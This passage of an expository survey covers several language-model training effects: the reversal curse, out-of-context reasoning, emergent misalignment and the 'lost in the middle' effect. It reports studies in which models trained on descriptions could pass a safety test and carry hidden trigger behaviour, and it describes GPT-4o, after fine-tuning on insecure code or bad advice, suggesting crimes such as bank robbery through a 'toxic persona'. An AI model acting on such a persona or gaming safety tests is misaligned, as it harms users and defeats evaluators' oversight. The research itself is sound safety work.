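A model that can answer in both directions may seem to have learned a single fact that it can use either way. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether masking makes models learn facts in this way by comparing ordinary next-token training with two kinds of masking. One was standard masked training, with attention in both directions. The other kept the left-to-right design but placed a copy of the sentence with blanks before the complete sentence, so the model could use later words in the copy while writing earlier ones.

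Models trained on next-token prediction scored close to 0 per cent on reversed facts. In the simplest dataset, each fact had three tokens, and the training text stated nearly 20,000 facts in both orders and another 200 in only one. The model still didn't learn to reverse those 200, so giving every entity its own token is not enough to produce Wang and Sun's positive result.

Both kinds of masking restored reversal. Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated the training, but let masking hide any part of the fact except the source. The source is the entity that comes first in the training sentence and is the answer to the reverse question.

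| Dataset | Standard masking | Left to right with masked copy | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

With the restriction, the models still saw masked text, and those with standard masking still attended in both directions, but they were no longer trained to recover the source from the rest of the fact. In the left-to-right version, the model still wrote the source in the complete sentence, but it could copy it from the preceding sentence. So the model has to predict the name from the other entity, not just produce it, as both weight asymmetry and the factorisation account imply.

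BICO had changed attention and prediction targets together, so its results could not show which mattered. The masked copy separates them, because it improves reversal with the causal mask in place. A further experiment suggests that prediction targets also matter in the trained direction. A model that had seen the second entity in every training sentence scored 0 per cent at predicting it when masking never hid that entity. However, training a model to predict the source isn't always enough. On the three-token facts, standard masking worked reliably only if it sometimes hid the source and sometimes the other entity.

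To find out how the successful models stored the facts, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the models' internal activations just before the answer. If a model stored each fact once and used it in both directions, its activations for the A-to-B question should resemble those for the B-to-A question more than those for other facts. They found no such resemblance in their sample of 20 facts. They also trained a simple classifier to tell apart two kinds of step, from a fact to its reverse and from a fact to some other fact. For the left-to-right models, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from steps to unrelated facts, and for standard masking it confused them mainly with steps to other facts about the same source.

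These results suggest two separate entries, one for each direction. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link between the entries remains possible. When Coda-Forno and colleagues put B in a sentence where A would have been the wrong answer, the models never gave A, so they had learned more than that A and B belong together.

Separate entries are consistent with Jeon and colleagues' shared storage because the two findings concern different comparisons. Jeon and colleagues compare two ways of recovering Alice from Bob, with Bob to the right or left of the blank, and both use the weight from Bob to Alice. Coda-Forno and colleagues compare recovering Alice from Bob with recovering Bob from Alice. These use two different weights in Zhu and colleagues' table, and masking trains each of them separately.

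Masking thus removes the failure without teaching the model that the fact is reversible. A rise from 0 to 100 per cent does not show that the model has learned this, because the same rise occurs if it has learned the second direction as an extra fact. Wang and Sun had similarly argued that reversed text and masking sidestep the problem, because the two directions are still not stored as one piece.

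Editing a stored fact would be a better test than comparing activations. Wang and Sun cite a study in which researchers changed a fact in one direction and found that the models did not update it in the other. Researchers could make the same edit in a model trained with masking to answer both ways. If the two directions share a stored entry, giving Daphne Barrington a different film should also change the model's answer to who directed that film. If they don't, the model will give the same answer as before.

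## Out-of-context reasoning, from surprising inferences to a shared theory

The reversal curse surprised people because models concluded too little from their training text. Researchers found cases at about the same time where models inferred more than expected. After fine-tuning, a model would act on information that wasn't in the prompt, and sometimes on a conclusion that no training document stated. This is called out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts learned in training rather than given in the prompt.

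Suppose a model's training text describes a chatbot that speaks German but gives no examples of its answers. If the model then replies in German to an English question about the weather, and the prompt never mentions German, the reply requires out-of-context reasoning. If the prompt had told the model to use German, it would only have had to follow an instruction. If the training text had contained the same question with a German answer, the model might simply have been repeating it. Experimenters also stop the model from writing out its reasoning first, because any fact it writes down becomes part of its context.

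### Acting on a description

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether a model could use what it had read about a safety test to pass it. They invented seven chatbots and gave each a task. For example, Pangolin answers in German, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with that country's calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of their answers. Then they asked 100 questions per chatbot, using prompts that named the chatbot but not its task.

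At first this failed. With 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 got at most 6 per cent of the answers right, compared with 2 per cent before fine-tuning, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17 per cent. Without paraphrases, adding worked examples of other chatbots' tasks didn't help. Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions but were much worse at acting on them, so memory wasn't the main obstacle.

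A harder version identified the chatbot only by its maker, a fictitious company called Latent. The model had to combine two facts from separate documents, that Latent made Pangolin and that Pangolin speaks German. The best model scored only 9 per cent across the seven tasks. However, on the Pangolin task, GPT-3 models given one wording of the prompt answered most questions in German, which is hard to explain unless they had combined the two facts.

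The clearest evidence comes from a comparison of two versions of Llama-7B. Both had trained on the chatbot descriptions, but one training set left out those of Pangolin. Berglund and colleagues then trained both models by trial and error to write film reviews as Pangolin, with the reward

reward = positive sentiment (0 to 1) + 10 if the review is in German

After 500 steps, the model that had read about Pangolin was writing 88 per cent of its reviews in German, and its average reward reached 9.16. The other model never learned to write in German, and its average reward levelled off at 0.94. The two training sets differed by less than 10 per cent, so the descriptions of Pangolin almost certainly caused the difference.

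Berglund and colleagues also discovered the reversal curse in the course of this project.

### Inferring what no document states

Pangolin's description was written down in the training text. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) instead trained models on text that gave only indirect evidence for a fact. In one task, they gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". The training text gave each city's distance and direction, with some noise added, from known cities at least 2,000 km away. A single distance, such as 16,900 km from Sydney, fits every point on a large circle, so the model had to combine many statements to identify the city.

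After training on about 5,000 statements per city, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56 per cent of the time. It could also answer questions that depended on knowing the city. When asked which food people eat in City 50337, with the wrong options taken from neighbouring countries, it gave the right food an average probability of 57 per cent.

Another task gave models the inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions with meaningless names. The models could then write definitions of most of the simple ones, such as x + 14. They could also define x + 883, a formula unlikely to be common in pretraining text, but they struggled with more complicated formulas. A model might write "x + 14" for any function, so Treutlein and colleagues checked how often it gave the same definition when asked about the others. A model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would be right about 5 per cent of the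 time.

The models could also work out a function's input from its output, although the training text always put the input first. This looks like an exception to the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the curse applies to arbitrary links between new names, whereas these models had learned a simple rule and already knew from pretraining how to invert such rules.

A task with biased coins shows how much evidence a model can combine. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The models rarely stated the right bias. But those trained on the 80 per cent coin gave that answer a higher probability than the other models did, which was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly.

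Treutlein and colleagues tested whether the models inferred the answers during training or only when questioned, by recalling training examples. They put up to 200 training examples in the prompt of GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning it. The model essentially failed on the cities and coins, so the inference probably took place during training. The comparison is somewhat unfair because fine-tuning used thousands of examples, but going from 10 to 200 in the prompt made little difference.

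Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their percentages are weak evidence about current models. Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable, but the two studies established an effect that others could reproduce and try to explain.

### A single vector can be enough

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for what fine-tuning had changed inside the model. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves a layer's weights W alone and trains a small addition to them:

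output = Wx + BAx

Here x is the layer's input, and B and A are narrow tables of weights. Wang and colleagues chose a width that allowed the added part, BAx, to vary in 64 independent directions. They trained such an addition in one layer of Google's Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vector it added at 40 positions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of a French and Spanish fleet.

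In nearly all of the 780 pairs, the two vectors pointed along the same line. Their cosine similarity, ignoring the sign, was close to 1, while random directions in a 64-dimensional space would average about 0.1. Although the addition could have responded differently to each text, it had learned something close to a steering vector, a fixed vector added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour.

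Wang and colleagues then trained a single fixed vector directly, without LoRA, on the tasks with unnamed cities and functions and on two other tasks that Betley and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2025.

| Task | Training | Test question | Does a fixed vector work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe | always choose the risky option, or always the safe one | is the model itself risky or safe? | yes |
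| Functions | inputs and outputs | what is the function? | yes |
| Locations | distances and directions | which city is it? | yes |
| Risk with a trigger | take risks only when a trigger appears | does the model have a trigger? | no, and neither does LoRA |

On the first three tasks, the fixed vector did at least as well as LoRA. On the last task, both methods taught the model to take risks at the right times, but it answered questions about the trigger worse than before training. That task doesn't test the explanation, since no out-of-context reasoning occurred.

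The proposed explanation is that the model already has a representation of a concept such as caution, which it uses for many purposes. Moving the activations towards that representation is an easy way to do better on the training examples, and it also changes the answers to other questions about the concept. The vector for safe behaviour fits this explanation, since the tokens it makes more probable include "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, although they also include the unrelated word "clarinet".

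Other results fit less well. The tokens that the vector for Tokyo favoured, such as "engender", had no apparent connection with the city. If training moves "City 12345" towards London, the learned vector should resemble the difference between the model's activations for the two names. But when Wang and colleagues made this comparison for functions, they found very little resemblance. Repeated training runs on the same function also produced quite different vectors. Several vectors can evidently have the same effect, so it isn't clear that they all work by reaching one existing representation.

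Adding LoRA to every layer, the usual approach, also produced almost no out-of-context reasoning on the city and function tasks. Treutlein and colleagues got their results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. A fixed vector is therefore a possible explanation of the GPT-3.5 results and a much stronger explanation of the Gemma results.

### Why training fills in the missing fact

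A vector pointing to an existing concept can't easily explain a conclusion that makes no sense outside the training text. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on invented people who each lived in one of five cities. For 20 per cent of the people, the training text also gave their language. The models then had to say what the others spoke. In one version the pairs were real, such as Paris and French. In another, Huang and colleagues shuffled them, so that people in Paris might speak Japanese. Three further versions paired unrelated things, such as a sport and a kind of music.

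The scores below are the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 means the model ranked it first. A model that ranked the five languages above the other candidates, but in random order, would average 2.

| Model | City and true language | City and shuffled language | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
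| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a single mechanism produces both correct generalisation and hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact. The models do learn most of the arbitrary pairs to some degree, often from only four people per pair. But several scores are close to 2, and two of Qwen's are well above it. The models also knew before fine-tuning that Parisians speak French, so the first column is a weak test of learning a new rule. The word "hallucination" is debatable because the arbitrary pairs hold without exception in the training text, and the conclusion that Raul follows the pattern is false only given what else we know.

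The theoretical part explains why a model would learn such a pattern. It analyzes a one-layer transformer in which two tables of weights, the value matrix and the output matrix, determine how the input tokens contribute to each answer's score. The two can be multiplied into one combined matrix, and a model trained with that matrix can represent exactly the same functions as one trained with the two separate matrices. In an experiment using facts about 80 people, both versions learned the training text perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices inferred the missing facts.

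The difference comes from which solution gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to find when many would fit the data. With a combined table, it favours the one with the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With separate factors, it favours the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that is low when a few shared patterns account for the whole table. Here is a simplified case with four entries, one of which the training text doesn't determine:

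| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

For a table of two rows and two columns, the nuclear norm is

√(sum of squared entries + 2 × |difference between the two diagonal products|)

The diagonal products here are 1 × x and 1 × 1. Trying several values of x gives:

| x | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
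| 1.5 | 2.29 | 2.50 |

The Frobenius norm is smallest when x is 0, so the model learns nothing about Raul's language. But the nuclear norm is smallest when x is 1, because Raul's row is then identical to Alice's and one pattern describes both. Training on two factors therefore fills in the missing value.

The theorem of Huang and colleagues covers many people and competing answers. It measures the lead of the right answer's score over any wrong one, on a scale where every fact in the training text has a lead of at least 1. For the missing facts, the combined table gives no lead over the other possible languages. With separate factors the lead is at least

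√(people with both facts / people with one fact), or 1 if that is smaller

With 20 per cent of the people in the first group, the minimum is √(20/80), or 0.5. The minimum is above zero even if only one person per city has both facts, which is consistent with how few examples the large models needed. The formula does not depend on whether living in Paris is related to speaking French, so false inferences follow from the theory as directly as true ones.

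The proof assumes that the model always gives equal attention to the person and the relation. Huang and colleagues leave trainable attention with separate factors to future work. They also warn theorists against merging the two tables for convenience, because this can remove the effect under study. Zhu and colleagues had merged them in their proof of weight asymmetry, so it is unclear whether the reversal curse would disappear in a model that keeps them separate.

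### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues proved that when the same kind of one-layer model with separate factors is trained only on facts like "Alice's husband is Bob", it scores the right answer to the reverse question no higher than the other wives' names. The right answer does score higher if the training data also includes sentences that map each person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These sentences, which Ma and colleagues call an identity bridge, contain no information about who is married to whom.

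A table with the person in the question on the left and the answer at the top shows how this works:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 (name) | 1 (husband) |
| Bob | x (wife) | 1 (name) |

As in the earlier puzzle, three entries are 1, and the nuclear norm is smallest when the fourth, x, is also 1. Without the identity sentences, only the husband entry has to be 1. If the two name entries are 0, the nuclear norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is 0. So the same preference for simple tables can produce the reversal curse or remove it, depending on what else is in the training text.

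Ma and colleagues also prove that the bridged reversal task is equivalent to an out-of-context reasoning task. The trick is to treat "Alice's husband" as a person in his own right:

| | Name | Wife |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's husband | Bob | Alice |
| Bob | Bob | not in the training text |

Alice's husband and Bob share a name, much as two people might live in the same city. Alice's husband is known to be married to Alice, and the model has to extend that fact to Bob. A theory of why models make unwarranted inferences therefore also predicts when they will start making valid ones they had missed.

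### Testing the assumption about relations

The proof that the bridge works requires "wife" to have an embedding exactly opposite to that of "husband", and "name" to have an embedding of zero. Ma and colleagues defend this as an idealisation of the well-known finding that the embedding of "king" minus that of "man" plus that of "woman" lands near that of "queen". But that finding concerns the differences between pairs of words, and doesn't show that "husband" and "wife" point in opposite directions. Words that occur in such similar sentences usually have similar embeddings.

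The assumption matters a lot in the one-layer model, where an answer's score is the sum of a contribution from the person and one from the relation. Suppose every trained fact needs a lead of exactly 1.

1. "The name of Alice is Alice" requires the word "Alice" to favour the answer "Alice" over "Bob" by 1, because "name" contributes nothing.
2. "Alice's husband is Bob" has to overcome that and still leave "Bob" ahead by 1, so "husband" must favour "Bob" by 2.
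3. "The name of Bob is Bob" requires the word "Bob" to favour the answer "Bob" by 1.

If the embedding of "wife" is the exact opposite of the embedding of "husband", "wife" favours "Alice" by 2, and the model answers "Bob's wife" with "Alice" by a margin of 1. But if the two embeddings are unrelated, training on these sentences doesn't change what "wife" contributes. The model then treats "Bob's wife" like "Bob's name" and answers "Bob".

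This is close to what happened in a real language model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 invented marriages between people with ordinary names. With plain sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts, and it ended up naming the husband as his own wife about 60 per cent of the time. It may simply have learned to copy the name in the question, so the result doesn't prove the assumption false. Ma and colleagues don't report any measurement of Llama's relation embeddings that would settle the question.

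The model succeeded on the rewritten form of the task, which used sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". With these sentences, and with each original fact repeated six times, accuracy on reverse questions rose from near zero to about 50 per cent. The same happened with parents and children. The training text still had no questions that gave Bob and required Alice as the answer, but it did have questions about wives. The model could therefore learn what "wife" contributes without "wife" having to be the opposite of "husband". The result is good evidence for the link with out-of-context reasoning, but it barely tests the assumption.

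Weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, is known to favour a small nuclear norm when two tables are multiplied together. Raising it from 0.15 to 0.20, roughly the intervention needed for the third test, increased reversal accuracy from 12 to 50 per cent. Accuracy peaked at 55 per cent with a decay of 0.30 and fell to 33 per cent at 0.45, perhaps because decay that strong also interferes with learning the facts.

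The length of names mattered even more. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent when each name was a number that formed a single token, but only 10 per cent when names were three tokens long. The theory gives every person a single embedding, so it cannot explain this gap. Even the 50 per cent is close to a best case, because Ma and colleagues searched for the training settings that worked best.

### Emergent misalignment

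In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a broader and more worrying effect of narrow training, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), they discovered the effect by accident.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Training on insecure code is therefore not enough to produce the effect. It seems to depend on what the examples suggest about the assistant that wrote them, although no example states this. Similarly, in the risky-or-safe task, a model trained only to make choices could afterwards describe itself as risky.

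Explanations followed within months. By June 2025, a team at OpenAI had reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). After training on incorrect advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously absurd advice.

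The OpenAI team also tried reinforcement learning, which only scores each answer. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for incorrect answers, and it too became misaligned. In the earlier experiments, the bad answers came from a model prompted to produce them, so fine-tuning might have passed on that model's malicious tendencies along with its mistakes. A score carries far less information than a written answer, which makes this explanation unlikely. Some of o3-mini's reasoning also mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

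To study GPT-4o's activations, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Each component corresponds to a direction in the activations. From 2.1 million components, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers, then steered the model with each. Ten stood out, and the strongest, which the team called the "toxic persona", is most active on text in which morally dubious characters speak. Several others respond to sarcasm.

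Adding the toxic persona's direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better, so the proposed cause was tested in both directions. The explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Making such a character more active makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, but it also brings out the character's other habits. Like the explanation based on steering vectors in Gemma, this one depends on a concept the model had before fine-tuning.

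The component also separated misaligned from aligned models perfectly, but this is less impressive because the researchers had picked it by comparing some of the same models. Mixing good and bad examples provided a better test. With 5 per cent bad examples, the component was already clearly more active, although the model gave no misaligned answers in the evaluation. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code.

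The toxic persona explains only part of the behaviour. Steering with it makes a model recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, whereas models trained on bad advice do both. None of the ten components reproduced the full pattern of any fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a limited understanding of how the components produce the behaviour.

Other studies from 2025 support the idea of a simple internal change. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues produced the effect with a LoRA that modified a single table of weights and could act in only one direction. Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models and could use one model's direction to suppress misalignment in another. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. But the OpenAI team found about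 as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so the loss of safety training can't be the only cause.

Two papers from 2026 question both the explanation and the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* criticises earlier studies for using different data and training methods and mostly reporting separate discoveries, without a common guiding principle. It uses similarities between representations to examine whether the spread of bad behaviour is surprising given the base model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* points out that similar directions in two models don't show that the same parts produce the behaviour, and sets out to test whether attention heads shared by the models also have similar causal effects.

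*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is the most direct challenge. Its experiments also produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but the result was very sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data, and the paper found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. It also disputes how easily the damage can be undone. The OpenAI team had restored a misaligned GPT-4o almost completely with about 120 examples of secure code, and nearly as well with correct health advice. *An Emergent Mirage* reports similarly fast recovery at first, but attributes most of it to differences in answer length. Once the lengths matched, models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned behaviour. Health advice and code probably differ in length as well, so the OpenAI result needs repeating with answers of equal length.

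## Choosing between explanations of the "lost in the middle" effect

Glitch tokens and the reversal curse both trace back to what was or wasn't in a model's training data, but models can also fail to use information in the prompt itself. In 2023, researchers found that models often used a passage well when it was at the start or end of a long prompt and badly when it was in the middle, an effect they called "lost in the middle". Later work has attributed it to the transformer's design, the encoding of position and the training tasks, and there is some evidence for each.

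### The experiments of 2023

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question together with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The 2,655 questions were real Google searches. The other passages were plausible distractors, because they were the ones a search system ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. Liu and colleagues moved the answer passage to different places in the list. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when that passage came first or last and lower in between. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the passage's position could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

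For comparison, they also asked the questions with no passages at all, and with only the passage that held the answer.

| Model | No passages | Only the answer passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 88.3% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 76.1% |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0% | 83.4% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 81.9% |

With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below the 56.1 per cent it achieved without any passages. It may still have got some information from the middle of the prompt, because other parts of the task could have lowered its score. The instructions told it to answer using only the search results, which discourages a model from using what it remembers, and the distractors could have misled it.

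A second task used random identifiers instead of natural language. The prompt listed 75, 140 or 300 key-value pairs, and the model had to return the value for one key. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the requested pair was in the middle, and with 300 pairs the long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6 per cent accuracy at its worst position.

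That score rose to 100 per cent when Liu and colleagues stated the requested key before the list as well as after it. If the key comes only at the end, the causal mask prevents the model from using it while processing the pairs. But stating the question both before and after Wikipedia passages hardly changed the curve, so the mask can't be the whole explanation.

Liu and colleagues also tested some simple explanations. MPT-30B had the curve even before it was fine-tuned on instructions, which usually come at the start of a prompt and so might have taught models to use the start best. After the fine-tuning, the gap between its best and worst positions shrank from nearly 10 points to about 4. GPT-3.5-Turbo and its long-context version gave almost identical curves on prompts that fitted both, so a longer context window didn't help. Model size did affect the curve. The smallest Llama-2 model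 did better only when the relevant information was at the end of the prompt, while the two larger ones did better when it was at either end.

### How much of the curve remains

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 20-passage arrangement with recent models and a different set of questions, 500 in each of four languages. It tested the answer passage in five positions. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores at its best and worst positions when it answered without thinking first.

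| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still showed a U-shape, but a far shallower one than GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Some of the remaining unevenness may be chance. Chance alone would usually produce some gap between the best and worst of five scores, and 2.1 points is only about ten questions out of 500. The two DeepSeek models had more even scores when they could think first. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which thinking helped DeepSeek-V3.2. In two thirds of them, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting passages or to pick out the most relevant one.

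However, the comparison with 2023 favors the newer models because they had an easier test. Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random from the same dataset, while Liu and colleagues chose the most relevant ones they could find. A passage about an unrelated subject is much easier to ignore than one that nearly answers the question. These figures therefore don't show how much of the improvement comes from the models themselves.

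Models do much worse on a harder test. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed school mathematics problems in filler text, with 50 problems per condition. At a length of about 8,000 tokens, a Qwen model solved 4 per cent of the problems placed in the middle, MiMo-v2-Flash 22 per cent and Kimi k2.5 40 per cent. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models to within 4 percentage points of their accuracy on problems placed only at the end. At 64,000 tokens, the second copy fully restored accuracy for only two of the four models that had shown a drop at that length.

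Putting both copies in the middle raised MiMo-v2-Flash to 70 per cent and Kimi k2.5 to 92, while Qwen stayed at 4. So Kimi k2.5 can evidently read and solve a problem in the middle. In this test the text in the middle is the task itself, not a fact needed for a question at the end, and part of the failure may be that the model doesn't treat the problem as the question it has to answer. That would be a different weakness from failing to retrieve a fact, though both reduce performance when the text is in the middle.

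The curve is also sometimes absent. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the pieces of a harmful request through a long text and tested whether models avoided fulfilling it. In prompts of 16,000 tokens, the position of the pieces made little difference to the behaviour of GPT-oss-120b. In other tests, models can lose just their advantage on text at the start. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-context tests with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with text near the end. In long inputs, they often handled facts in the middle better than facts at the start.

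An explanation has to allow for how the effect varies in current models. It is small on plain questions about documents but large for some models when the task is buried in the input, and its shape changes with the length of the input.

### Eight tokens and two layers

The architectural explanation starts with the causal mask and the residual connection. A small example illustrates how these can bias a model towards both ends of a text without any learning.

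A simple example has eight tokens and two layers. In each layer, a position's new content is half its own previous content and half the plain average of the previous content at all positions up to and including itself. The average stands for attention, and the retained half stands for the residual connection. The aim is to calculate how much each original token contributes to the final content of position 8, from which the model would predict the next token.

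A token's content can reach position 8 in three ways. Position 8 keeps its own content through both layers with a weight of ½ × ½, or 0.25, which adds weight only to token 8. Content can also pass through the average in one of the two layers, which adds ½ × ⅛, or 0.0625, for every token. Finally, it can pass through the average in both layers. Token 1 gains the most from this because it is included in all eight averages in the first layer, while token 7 is included in only two.

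| Token | Kept in both layers | Averaged in one | Averaged in both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0849 | 0.147 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0537 | 0.116 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0381 | 0.101 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0276 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0198 | 0.082 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0136 | 0.076 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0084 | 0.071 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0039 | 0.316 |

The first and last tokens have the largest weights in this example, which explains why both ends have an advantage. But the lowest weight is at token 7, just before the end, whereas the observed trough is in the middle.

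### A curve before training

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives the same kind of curve for any number of tokens and layers. A plain average describes attention in an untrained transformer fairly well, because the queries and keys are random, so attention scores are close to zero and every earlier position gets nearly the same weight.

For long texts, the part of the weight that comes from repeated averaging has a simple form. If x is a token's position as a fraction of the text and its content passes through H averages, then

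density at x = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one average the density is 1 everywhere, so no position has an advantage. With two averages, the density is 4.6 for a token 1 per cent of the way in, 0.69 halfway and 0.11 at 90 per cent. More averages make the density steeper near the start. The residual connection adds a separate spike at the last token.

To test the derivation, Chowdhury measured how much a small change in each input embedding would change the model's output at the last position. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model reading 2,048 tokens, this influence was high at both ends of the input, and the ranking of positions by influence matched the theory almost exactly (a rank correlation of 0.99). Switching off the rotary position encoding made almost no difference, because rotating a random list of numbers gives another random list, so the attention scores stay close to zero either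 way. Untrained GPT-2 models showed a similar curve.

Chowdhury then measured the fully trained version of Qwen2. The U-shape was still there, and the ratio between the highest and lowest influence had grown from about 100 to about 1,000. But the advantage of the last token had spread over the final 10 to 15 per cent of the text, which Chowdhury explains as the model learning to take in the question. This moves the trough inward from just before the end, so even on Chowdhury's account, the trough's location depends partly on training.

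### How strongly each layer mixes

The curve in the example disappears if the same two ingredients act over more layers. With half-and-half mixing, each additional layer halves the weight that the last token keeps directly, while content from the first token continues to accumulate. The outcome depends on the average's share in each layer.

| Layers | Share of the average in each layer | Token 1 | Token 7 | Token 8 |
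|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.147 | 0.071 | 0.316 |
| 24 | 50% | 0.994 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 24 | 5% | 0.192 | 0.054 | 0.342 |

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) uses this dependence to correct an earlier theory. In 2025, Wu and colleagues proved that with attention alone and no residual connection, all influence ends up at the first token as layers are added. Deep language models don't behave like that, a discrepancy that Wu and colleagues listed as an open problem.

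Herasimchyk and colleagues let the share of attention vary from layer to layer. They prove that, under certain conditions on the weights, the outcome for an infinitely deep network depends on the sum of these shares. Later tokens keep some influence if the sum is finite, but the first token still ends up with all of it if the sum is infinite. A residual connection alone is not enough to prevent this collapse, because any fixed share above zero gives an infinite sum. Real models have finite depth, so the theorem doesn't determine the shape of their profiles.

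Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated the shares of attention and the residual connection in ten trained models from the sizes of the activations each contributes. They used these shares to predict each position's influence and compared the predictions with measured influence. They measured error as the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a fraction of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the error averaged 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 for a fixed share of one half and 0.09 for the estimated shares.

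For models with ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty for distance, the researchers left the content of the text out of the attention scores and based the prediction only on the mask, the penalties and the estimated shares. The error was still between 0.02 and 0.15 in the main experiment, so the content seems to matter little for the average profile. The researchers also scaled the output of attention up or down, and the theory correctly predicted whether the advantages of the start and end would grow or shrink in all 24 comparisons. This meets the third test, with influence as the effect.

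Chowdhury objects that shares measured in trained models can't show what the architecture does by itself. The objection is correct, but it limits only the claim about where the effect comes from. The theory isn't circular as an account of how trained models pass information along, because Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated the shares without using the measured influence.

### The pull of position encoding

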